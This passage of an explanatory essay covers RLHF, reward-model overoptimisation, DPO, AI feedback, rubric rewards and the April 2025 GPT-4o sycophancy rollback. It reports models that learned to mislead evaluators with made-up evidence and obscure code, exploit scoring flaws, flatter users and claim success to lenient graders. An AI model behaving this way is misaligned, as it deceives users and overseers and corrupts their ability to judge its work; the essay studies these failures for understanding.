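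The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. Labellers could reject the text, but the system used each rejection as more information about what the policy should write. The researchers suggested giving every labeller a way to halt training, like the cord that workers on a Toyota production line can pull.

#### Longer answers

More often, the policy learns an easy feature that the reward model scores highly. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the improvement from RLHF came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences, sorted the answers into groups of similar length, and measured how much of the rise in score remained within each group. They also trained policies without a reward model, rewarding answers only for how close they came to a target length.

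| Preferences | Average length before and after (tokens) | Share of score gain not due to length | Win rate with the reward model | Win rate with the length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT: people's choices between long answers | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack: votes on technical answers | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD: pairs written to order by a language model | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

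The win rates are measured against the model before reinforcement learning. Rewarding length alone worked about as well as rewarding the reward model's score. However, the judges were language models imitating human evaluators, and they may also favour longer responses.

Even so, length can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons. The policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. When Singhal and colleagues removed the KL penalty, its answers grew to 167 tokens and its win rate fell to 53%. They suspect that the penalty ruled out padding and repetition, so the policy had to lengthen its answers with more description.

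The 2% figure is also uncertain, because few WebGPT answers from before and after training were of similar length. With a penalty three times as large, the lengths overlapped more and the figure was 15%.

Singhal and colleagues traced the problem mainly to the reward models. The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly, but the WebGPT reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. The model predicted just 61.5% of people's choices. When the researchers balanced the data so that length no longer predicted the winner, its accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above guessing, because it had learned little about quality besides length.

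Better reward models reduce the effect but don't remove it. When labellers improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. As a result, their policy wrote longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered the rate at which people preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones by about 5 points, to about 65%.

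#### Misled evaluators

Optimisation might teach a model to make its mistakes more convincing, which would be worse than making its answers longer because length is easy to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this in two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, 35 people with experience of reading and answering questions had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens. In the other, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct.

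| Task | Reward during training | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reward model trained on general chat preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading | Reward model trained on judgements of this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy hardly improved. After training, the reading model made up more plausible evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the few tests the students tried, even when it failed others. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's and still made more mistakes.

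In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the reward came from the two simplest tests rather than a reward model, because people had checked programs in a similar way. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. They fixed one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim, though they accept that optimising for approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues showed that people can become worse at judging a model's answers after the model is trained against a flawed reward, but they didn't establish that ordinary RLHF has an effect of this size.

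### Fresh labels and their limits

The main remedy for overoptimisation is to collect a new round of labels on the current policy's answers and train a new reward model with them. If the policy has learned to produce a kind of answer that the old reward model overrates, labellers see examples of it and can reject them. Anthropic updated its models this way about once a week in 2022, and Meta collected preference labels in weekly batches for Llama 2.

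Ziegler and colleagues compared policies trained with and without fresh labels, using 60,000 labels in both cases. In the detailed results, people preferred the summaries from the policy with fresh labels for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, though the paper's introduction gives 71% for the Reddit posts. For the simpler task of continuing a story in a given style, fresh labels made no difference. Results varied a good deal between training runs, and the researchers could run only a few, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

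Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate what repeated rounds might achieve. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the total gain becomes

d(a − b log d + b log k)

Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, 0.69 × *b* × *d*. The rounds reduce the damage from unfamiliar answers but don't affect *a*, so random noise in the scores still limits the gains.

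This estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Taken literally, it implies that ten rounds could achieve ten times the best gain from one, which isn't credible. Gao and colleagues say the formula must fail beyond some number of rounds, and they didn't test it.

Developers who can't afford new labels can reweight the old ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that retrains the reward model as the policy changes, giving more weight to existing comparisons that are relevant to the policy's current answers. The method did better than ordinary PPO, even after the researchers tuned PPO's β, but they tested it mostly with a simulated judge. Reweighting also makes the reward model's estimates less stable, and it can't replace human judgements on kinds of answers that nobody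 has compared.

New labels correct the reward model's mistakes in predicting what labellers prefer, but not the labellers' own mistakes. If labellers prefer agreement to correction 62% of the time, they will do so at the same rate in a new batch of comparisons.

Repeated rounds can strengthen this bias. Suppose a developer trains at β = 1 and uses each round's policy as the reference model for the next. Agreement rises from 30% to 41%, then 54%, 66% and 76%. After four rounds, the policy agrees as often as it would after one round at β = 0.25. If the developer had kept the original reference model throughout, agreement would have stayed at 41%.

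Gao and colleagues describe this gap between people's labels and their real intentions as a separate source of overoptimisation, which their experiments couldn't measure. They cite a simulated robot hand from the early work on human preferences. People rewarded it for grasping a ball, and it learned to look as if it was doing so. More labels from people watching the same view would have rewarded the same behaviour.

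### What training selects and what the model aims at

Optimising against the reward model makes high-scoring behaviour more common, but that doesn't show whether the trained model has high scores as a goal. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people too readily assume it does.

In PPO, the reward determines how the program changes the policy's parameters. The policy doesn't receive the score in its prompt and doesn't need a concept of a score to improve. If agreeing with users gets more reward, training strengthens whatever computation led the model to agree. That computation could be a desire for approval, but it could equally be a habit of repeating the user's opinion.

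Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting reward over completing the task when it can't do both. In his example, an agent trained to eat pizza would be a reward optimizer if it took the reward and left the pizza.

A model that aims at high scores and a model that has only learned habits that score well can behave identically during training and differently afterwards. Suppose a developer tells a sycophantic model that a new reward model scores corrections above agreement. If the model aimed at high scores, it would start correcting users at once, but if it only had a habit of agreeing, it would continue to agree until further training changed the habit. The formula for the ideal policy gives only the probability of each answer, so it can't be used to distinguish the two kinds of model.

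One reply is that Turner's title treats two questions as one. The training algorithm does aim at reward, in the sense that it changes the policy to increase expected reward. Researchers have to find out for each model whether the resulting policy also aims at reward.

*When is reward ever the optimization target* records a stronger objection from the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. This is plainly true of some programs, such as the early TAMER, which always took the action with the highest predicted reward. Best-of-n also compares scores directly before choosing an answer. A language model trained with PPO has no such step built in, and in 2023 Turner added a note limiting his argument to algorithms of that type.

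That limit still applies to the training of InstructGPT, but it doesn't show what a more capable model might learn. PPO doesn't prevent a model from working out how developers score its answers and pursuing the score, if doing so earned more reward during training. Some critics think current language models already do this, and point to cases where models exploit flaws in their scoring instead of doing the task.

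Such cases count towards Turner's definition, which is about an agent's choices and doesn't require it to represent reward internally. But a model could also exploit a flaw because training reinforced that particular trick. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to change what earns reward, tell the model, and see whether it drops the trick before any further training.

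## Replacing the labellers or the reward model

Standard RLHF needs paid labellers, a separate reward model and a reinforcement learning run that is often expensive and hard to tune. Developers have found ways to do without each. People still make important decisions under every alternative, but they may be very different from the contractors who ranked InstructGPT's answers, and some never see an answer from the model they are helping to train.

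| Method | What people still supply | What stands between them and the model | When a team might choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation | Preference labels | The way the model itself generalises from the labelled pairs | It has a good set of comparisons but little computing power |
| User reactions | Clicks on answers to their own questions | Usually a model that predicts the clicks | It has a popular product and wants to know what satisfies users |
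| AI feedback | Written principles | A language model that applies them, often followed by a reward model | It needs more judgements than people can supply, or wants to spare people from reading harmful text |
| Expert rubrics | Criteria and weights for each task | A language model that checks each criterion | The task needs expertise and has no single right answer |
| Automatic checks | Problems with known answers, or tests | A program | The task is mathematics, coding or something else with a checkable result |

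### Training on the labels directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which researchers at Stanford introduced in 2023, keeps the preference labels and drops the reward model. It relies on the formula for the ideal policy, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(score/β). In RLHF, the scores come first and training looks for the policy. But the formula can also be solved for the score:

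r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Since the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' scores, that term cancels:

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β log [π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)] − β log [π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)]

A program can calculate everything on the right by running the policy and the reference model on the two answers. DPO puts this difference into the loss that normally trains a reward model, and adjusts the policy to reduce that loss. The policy then serves as its own reward model, and an answer's implicit reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model.

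At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the difference is 0 and the predicted chance of a labeller preferring A is 50%. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B. The difference becomes 0.14, and the prediction rises to 53%. For the prediction to reach 73%, the policy would have to raise the odds of A over B by a factor of about 22,000. A small β therefore lets the policy move far from the reference model, as it does in RLHF.

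The two methods also aim at the same result. In the earlier example of a user with a mistaken belief, labellers preferred agreement to correction 62% of the time, and the reference model agreed 30% of the time. DPO's loss is lowest when the difference in implicit reward between agreement and correction is 0.5. At β = 0.1, the policy would then agree 98% of the time, the same as the ideal RLHF policy. Removing the reward model therefore corrects neither the labellers' bias nor its amplification. Coyne extends almost all of his analysis of labellers' roles to DPO because the method leaves out only steps that come after the labelling.

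Human judgement is also indirect in DPO. In RLHF, the reward model extends the labellers' judgements to new text, whereas in DPO the policy itself does this, because changing its parameters to favour one labelled answer also changes the probability of many answers that nobody has compared. The policy doesn't generate any answers during standard DPO training, so nothing scores the text it would currently produce.

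The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers, so it can fall while both become less probable. For example, if the preferred answer's probability halves and the other's falls to a tenth of its earlier value, the preferred answer becomes five times as likely relative to the other as it was before. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may be better or worse.

#### Overoptimisation without a reward model

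DPO has no separate score to exploit, but its policies still get worse when training goes too far. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used seven values of β and three methods, which differ in how the loss depends on the difference in implicit reward.

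| Difference in favour of the labeller's choice | DPO loss | IPO loss | SLiC loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 9 | 0 |

When a pair has only one label, DPO's loss keeps falling however wide the difference becomes, so the penalty for leaving the reference model may not keep the policy close to it. IPO (identity preference optimisation) sets a target for the difference and penalises the policy for overshooting it. SLiC stops training the policy to widen the difference once it reaches the target.

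GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. Under all three methods, the models' win rate rose and then fell as the policy's distance from the reference model grew. Policies allowed to move furthest often did best after training on only a quarter of the data, then declined. The curve Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a simple quadratic in the same distance fitted them about equally well.

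The 1-billion-parameter model showed signs of overoptimisation almost immediately. IPO was less prone to it, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or none. Correcting for answer length changed the balance between movement and quality but didn't stop quality from declining, so padding can't be the whole cause.

A policy's implicit rewards could predict the labels more accurately without its summaries being any better, which makes it harder to know when to stop training. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between label accuracy and summary quality for DPO and SLiC, and the weak relationship for IPO came entirely from larger models doing better at both. A team using these methods therefore has to judge the model's answers directly at several points in training. The experiments used fairly small models and GPT-4 as the judge, so quality may peak at a different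 point for a large model judged by humans.

DPO is a sensible choice for a team that has suitable comparisons but doesn't have the resources to sample and score hundreds of thousands of answers. Olmo 3's developers used it to train their model to favour a strong model's answers over a weak model's.

### Reactions from users

Users know what they wanted when they wrote a prompt, while labellers have to guess. Many chatbots let users rate answers with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which gives the developer their judgements at almost no cost. OpenAI added a reward based on such ratings to the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew.

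A user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down is rating one answer, so the developer doesn't get a comparison. The developer can instead train a model to predict whether an answer will get a thumbs up, and use the prediction as a reward. But nobody has screened the users, given them labelling rules or asked them to check facts. They also often ask because they don't know the answer, which makes them poor judges of whether the answer they get is right.

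Most users never click thumbs up or thumbs down, and those who do may not be typical. Suppose 10,000 users get an answer that corrects them, another 10,000 get one that agrees with them, and 70% of each group are satisfied. If 1% of satisfied users click thumbs up and 5% of dissatisfied users click thumbs down, each kind of answer gets 70 positive clicks and 150 negative ones. Only 32% of clicks are positive, but that share is the same for both kinds of answer, so training a policy on the clicks would not favour either.

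Now suppose that satisfied users are twice as likely to click when the chatbot agrees with them. Agreement gets 140 positive clicks, and its share rises to 48%. A model that predicted these clicks would score agreement 0.69 higher than correction in log-odds, although users were equally satisfied with both. The developer couldn't detect this bias from the clicks alone, and more users would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

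Clicks also leave out everyone except the user. A person who asks for a convincing fake review may be delighted with the result. In Coyne's terms, clicks could be evidence of what satisfies users, but he thinks authority requires a random or representative group, and people who choose whether to click aren't one.

Companies disclose little about how they use reactions now. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company may train its models on interactions with products such as ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to users' privacy settings. OpenAI doesn't specify there whether this includes thumbs up and thumbs down, or whether any reaction affects a reward. The conversations could serve only as a source of prompts, which is very different from training a model to please the people who wrote them.

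### Principles that a model applies

In AI feedback, a language model judges the answers in place of a labeller. Anthropic published the best-known early version, Constitutional AI, in December 2022. Its two-stage procedure kept human comparisons for helpfulness but replaced those for harmlessness with a short list of principles, the "constitution".

In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. A program then prompted the model to criticise and rewrite its own answer using a randomly chosen principle. After several rounds with different principles, the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

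In the second stage, the fine-tuned model generated two answers to each harmful prompt. Given both answers and a principle, a language model assigned each answer a probability of being the better one, and these probabilities became the labels. The researchers trained a reward model on about 183,000 of these comparisons and about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness, then used reinforcement learning as usual.

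Besides contributing the principles, people wrote many of the harmful prompts and supplied all the helpfulness comparisons. The model that criticised and rewrote the answers had also been trained on earlier human comparisons. The main change was that people no longer had to read pairs of harmful answers and pick the less harmful one.

A written principle is easier to examine and debate than the standard implicit in 100,000 preference labels. But applying a principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" depends mostly on the model's judgment of what counts as harm and how much a small risk matters.

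#### What the laboratories disclosed in 2026

Claude's constitution is now a long published document describing the values and character that Anthropic wants its models to have. In January 2026, Anthropic said that Claude uses the document to create training data, including rankings of possible answers. In its July system card for Claude Opus 5, the company says that post-training aims to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the constitution's values. It also says there that paid workers help improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave).

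Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning". Preferences therefore still played a part in training one of the leading models of 2026, but the entry doesn't show how many came from people and how many from Claude.

Anthropic also uses the constitution in testing, and reports that Opus 5 did particularly well on following it in an automated audit of the model's behaviour. If the model that judges the training data and the model that runs the audit misapply a principle in the same way, the audit would miss the mistake, so human checks remain necessary even when both models apply the text consistently.

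OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI released the first draft in May 2024 and planned to use it as guidance for researchers and the people who provide feedback in RLHF. Later that year, the company described deliberative alignment, a method in which a language model with access to the written safety policies scores another model's answers.

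OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions reinforcement learning and "specific guidelines and model policies we've set" in its account of training, but no human labellers. OpenAI credits some of the model's better behaviour to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning", but doesn't specify who or what does the grading. In the card's example of how principles become training, the Model Spec sets out how models should treat teenagers, OpenAI's safety policies turn this into stricter limits on subjects such as eating disorders, and post-training teaches the model to apply those limits.

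According to the training-content summary, OpenAI and its suppliers created data for a wide range of tasks, and "experienced professionals" helped produce examples of office work. Three earlier models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, generated synthetic data. Specialised models may also have written examples for instruction following, safety and evaluation.

These documents show that people and models both contribute at the two companies, but not in what proportions. They also show that written rules matter to both companies. A few paragraphs about training that don't mention labellers are only weak evidence that OpenAI has stopped using them.

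### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, nobody needs to judge the answer because a program can check it. A person, or increasingly a model, writes a mathematics problem with a known solution or a programming task with tests. During training, the program gives a reward of 1 if the answer matches or the code passes, and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that this method depends on having a right answer to check against.

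Humans contribute by choosing the problems and deciding what the program checks. A poor choice, such as the two simple tests in Wen and colleagues' programming task, can do as much damage as a poor label.

A check on the final result also doesn't test how the model reached it. A model that gets a sum right by making two mistakes that cancel out still earns the full reward. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work by Yuan and colleagues, who added written criteria that penalise false reasoning steps in mathematics. It also reports that Chen and colleagues used automatic checks for problems with definite answers and written criteria for open-ended questions, and got better results than with either alone.

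### From an expert's rubric to a score

A rubric extends this approach to tasks with no single right answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats an automatic check as the simplest rubric, with one criterion that a program can test. A longer rubric has several weighted criteria, and a language model usually decides whether an answer meets them.

A tenancy lawyer might write a rubric for a tenant's question about a landlord who wants to keep the deposit to pay for repainting. She gives positive weights to things a good answer should contain and a negative weight to a mistake that could get the tenant evicted. During training, the policy writes two answers, and the grading model checks them against the rubric.

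| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that landlords usually can't charge for ordinary wear | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests asking for an itemised list of deductions | 3 | No | Yes |
| Points out that the rules depend on where the tenant lives | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Advises the tenant to stop paying rent | −5 | No | Yes |

The formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the weights of the good criteria an answer meets to the sizes of the negative weights for the bad criteria it avoids, then divides by the total size of all the weights, which is 15 here. Answer A earns 5 + 2 for what it includes and 5 for not suggesting a rent strike, so its reward is 12/15, or 0.80. Answer B earns 10/15, or 0.67. Training would make answers like A more common relative to answers like B.

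The lawyer never sees either answer, so her judgement affects the model only through the numbers she chose in advance. If she had given the bad advice a weight of −2, A would have scored 9/12 (0.75) and B 10/12 (0.83). The more dangerous answer would have scored higher, even though she had correctly listed the danger.

The formula also rewards an empty answer, which scores 5/15, or 0.33, because it avoids the bad criterion despite meeting none of the good ones. This baseline rises with the share of weight on mistakes, so a rubric made up mostly of things to avoid would give a high reward for saying almost nothing.

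The grading model's mistakes directly affect the reward. If it wrongly credited answer A with suggesting asking for an itemised list, perhaps because A mentioned deductions in passing, the reward would rise from 0.80 to a perfect 1.00. If it made this mistake consistently, the policy could learn to mention deductions without giving the advice.

#### How reliable are the graders?

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a demanding version of this kind of grading. They gathered 1,019 records of AI agents carrying out tasks on computers and phones, some up to 100 steps long. Each record included screenshots, the agent's actions and its reasoning. Three people independently decided whether the agent had completed the task, and two senior reviewers settled any disagreement. The labelling and checking took about 800 hours.

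The researchers then gave the same job to 27 AI models. The best ones did reasonably well on the full set, but on 284 hard cases none reached 70% accuracy, and the average was 52%. The human judges had initially disagreed on most of these hard cases, so some were difficult for anyone to judge.

The direction of the errors matters more for training than their number. The models were much more likely to pass a failed run than to fail a successful one, especially when the agent reported that it had finished. They relied more on the agent's account of its work than on the screenshots. An agent trained on such judgments would earn rewards for claiming success, whereas random errors would mostly slow its learning.

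The most reliable graders, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were also too expensive for the millions of judgements that training can require. Sun and colleagues therefore trained two smaller models on nearly 100,000 judgements, without collecting new human labels for this training. The smaller models were nearly as accurate as the best graders, at between a thirtieth and a sixtieth of the cost.

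Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which may grade better. Reading 100 screenshots is also harder than checking whether a short answer mentions an itemised list. The experiment measured one overall verdict for each run, so it doesn't give an error rate for a rubric with narrow, clearly worded criteria. Its results are still a reason for developers to measure their grader's false passes and false failures separately, since an overall accuracy figure would hide the leniency.

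Rubrics can improve a model even when the grading is imperfect. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Mehta and colleagues used expert-written criteria as rewards for following complex instructions. The trained models, which had 4 billion to 235 billion parameters, also improved on AI agent tests that weren't part of their training.

### The market for criteria

Reports from 2026 describe a large business in hiring professionals to write this material. The most prominent supplier is Mercor, a San Francisco company that began in 2023 by matching overseas engineers with technology firms. It switched to training data when AI developers kept asking it to find experts. Business Report's *How today’s AI trainers could be tomorrow’s displaced workers* puts its value at $10 billion and describes doctors, lawyers and consultants breaking their jobs into step-by-step tasks.

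The labeller's job has changed since InstructGPT. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes a former content marketer, called Katya in the article, who joined several hundred people inventing questions that chatbot users might ask. They wrote an ideal answer to each question, then a detailed list of criteria for what made it ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. An InstructGPT labeller ranking answers did only a small part of this work.

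凤凰网 also attributes the change to the limits of ratings, which had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable for much practical work. Coding was an exception, because a program could test the result and the model could learn by trial and error. AI companies then set out to create similar tests for work such as financial analysis and advertising copy, and have spent billions of dollars on criteria from professionals.

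Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). One Mercor advertisement, *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, offers $50 to $60 an hour for 10 to 20 hours a week of writing research questions, answers and "evaluation materials". At those rates, $133 a day would pay for about two and a half hours of work, so the average contractor is probably part-time. Specialists can earn $150 an hour or more, according to Bianet.

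The work is insecure even when it pays well. Katya's first project stopped two days after she joined and never restarted. A writer in Longreads (2026) describes losing seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026, sometimes while typing a rubric. Frequent cancellations could also affect the data, because people who have just learned what a client wants may be gone a few days later, but none of these accounts measures that effect.

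People still do comparing and rating work. Katya's next job was to judge a chatbot's conversations with users for tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions. Many of the users seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. Futurism describes a video editor who spent six months captioning and rating clips for Mercor.

#### What the reports can't establish

These accounts don't show that the leading laboratories have replaced preference labels with rubrics, because the workers usually don't know whose model they are training. Katya's managers referred only to "the client", and Mercor wrote only "a leading AI lab" in its advertisement. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been Mercor customers, but this doesn't connect either company to a particular project.

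A worker also can't see what happens to a rubric after submitting it. A developer could use it as a reward, use it to test finished models, or throw it away. The ideal answer written alongside it could become a demonstration for supervised fine-tuning. Mercor advertises work that will "benchmark and improve" models, which covers both testing and training.

The reports also focus on firms that specialise in expert work. They don't include the number of comparisons that the same laboratories buy elsewhere, collect from staff or generate with models. Spending on rubrics could therefore rise while the supply of preference labels stays steady or even grows.

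The companies' own documents show only that OpenAI paid professionals to create data, and that Anthropic paid workers to select preferred answers and trained on preference data. Neither company has published how many rubrics it uses, who writes them or how much they affect the reward.

### Whose judgement a rubric contains

One argument for written criteria is that a rubric contains its author's reasons, which a preference label leaves out. If the lawyer's list gives no credit for politeness, the policy can't earn points just for being polite, and anyone who disagrees with her can see which line to change.

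This protection is incomplete because longer answers can still score higher, since every extra sentence is another chance to meet a criterion. The lawyer could add a penalty for padding, or for any other problem, but she would have to think of it first. Even DeepMind's detailed rules for Sparrow missed some problems, and the policy can make a problem worse when the reward doesn't account for it.

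The lawyer's own biases also become harder to see if only one expert writes each rubric. When several labellers compare the same answers, their disagreement shows up in the data. With a single expert there is no disagreement to record, so a debatable weight looks as definite as an established fact. Another tenancy lawyer might consider local differences the most important point and give them a weight of 5 instead of 2.

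The grading model makes some of the remaining judgements. A criterion such as "suggests asking for an itemised list" leaves little room for interpretation, but "explains the law clearly" depends almost entirely on the model's idea of clarity. The model's odd preferences affect every answer it grades, whereas a single labeller's affect only the answers that person judges, and the policy can learn the model's preferences over the whole training run.

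The objection is therefore largely right. Written criteria mostly move human bias to an earlier stage, where fewer people make more of the decisions. They are still an improvement when they are specific enough that two careful readers would apply them the same way, as is often the case in law, medicine and engineering. For humour, tact or political balance, a rubric may only give a precise number to a preference that a direct comparison would have captured more accurately.

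Some developers now have models write the rubrics, or derive them from people's comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* lists both among recent approaches. A rubric derived from comparisons can reintroduce the labellers' biases as official-looking criteria. If labellers tended to choose longer answers, for instance, the rubric might include "gives a thorough explanation".

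A team can measure how much the reward depends on who writes the rubric by having two specialists independently write rubrics for the same prompts. If the two rubrics often rank pairs of answers in opposite orders, the reward reflects the choice of specialist as much as the quality of the answer.

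## Checking the trained model with people

After training, people can still judge the model and decide whether to release it. Evaluators often choose between two answers to a prompt, as labellers do to train the reward model. The evaluators' choices are instead totalled to help someone decide whether to keep the model, retrain it or drop it.

These decisions still shape the models that people use. Suppose a team trains eight policies, each with a different β, and releases the one that evaluators like best. The evaluators' choices determined β, even though they never entered the reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar process for ChatGPT, in which developers often test many small training changes separately, combine them into one model and evaluate that model for launch. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, all focused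 on personality and helpfulness. If a company repeatedly keeps what evaluators like and drops the rest, its models drift towards the evaluators' tastes, including mistaken ones.

### InstructGPT's win rates

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter model to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, to GPT-3 with worked examples in 71%, and to a model trained only on demonstrations in 73%. The 73% figure is the best guide to what the reward model and reinforcement learning added, because InstructGPT and the demonstration-only model had both learned from demonstrations.

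Labellers also preferred outputs from the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. By this measure, training on human feedback improved outputs more than increasing the model's size a hundredfold did.

The test prompts may have favoured InstructGPT, since customers had written them for earlier versions of it. The researchers therefore repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results barely changed.

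A model with a high win rate isn't necessarily better in every way. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size, although the larger InstructGPT models improved.

The 85% figure has a margin of error of 3 points, consistent with about 540 independent comparisons. More comparisons would shrink the margin, but they wouldn't correct a bias the evaluators share.

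### Testing with the same labellers

Ziegler and colleagues used Scale AI's labellers both to train their models and to evaluate them, and called this "perilous". A good result shows that the reward model and the policy have fitted the labellers' judgements, but not that those judgements capture what the researchers care about. Training also encourages the policy to exploit any quirks in the labelling. The models' summaries, for example, won partly because labellers liked copied sentences. The researchers published samples of the output so that readers could judge for themselves.

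The earlier example of a user with a mistaken belief shows how large the effect can be. Labellers preferred agreement to correction 62% of the time, and training at β = 0.1 raised the policy's rate of agreement from 30% to 98%. Suppose the same labellers compare the policy with the reference model on such prompts.

| What the two models do | How often | New policy's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| The new policy agrees and the reference model corrects | 68.6% | 62% |
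| The new policy corrects and the reference model agrees | 0.6% | 38% |
| Both do the same | 30.8% | 50% |
| **All comparisons** | **100%** | **58%** |

The evaluation would show an improvement, even though the only change is that the model endorses more false beliefs.

### What held-out labellers can rule out

The held-out labellers, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training labellers did, so the model had learned more than the training labellers' own preferences.

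A second group of labellers can reveal only problems that affect the two groups differently.

| Possible problem | Would held-out labellers reveal it? |
|---|---|
| The policy learned the habits of particular training labellers | Yes, because its win rate would fall |
| The screening test selected people with unusual tastes | Probably, if the test prompts include the subjects on which those tastes differ |
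| The labelling rules reward the wrong thing | Not if both groups follow the same rules |
| Most people share a bias, such as a preference for agreement | No |
| An answer contains a mistake that labellers can't spot | Not if the new labellers have the same knowledge, tools and time |
| Labellers misunderstand what users want | Not if both groups misread the prompts in the same way |

In the example above, new labellers who also preferred agreement 62% of the time would give the policy the same 58% win rate. InstructGPT's evaluation was more independent of its training labels in one respect, because its rules put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness, the reverse of the order used for those labels.

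### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two accounts of what followed. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, fresher data, and an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when developers tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that optimisation then amplifies that preference.

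#### What the checks found

OpenAI ran four kinds of check before launch:

- **Offline tests** measured mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality on fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good.
- **Safety tests** could block a launch, but they mostly looked for harm that a malicious user might cause. OpenAI also measured problems such as hallucination, mainly to track progress.
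- **A live trial**, or A/B test, gave the new version to a small number of users. They seemed to like it.
- **Expert testers** talked to the model at length, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process. The testers didn't name the problem either, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style.

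The users' approval therefore conflicted with the testers' unease. OpenAI followed the users and launched the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday, after two days of monitoring early use and feedback, the company saw that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing text that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

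#### Why the trial was weak evidence

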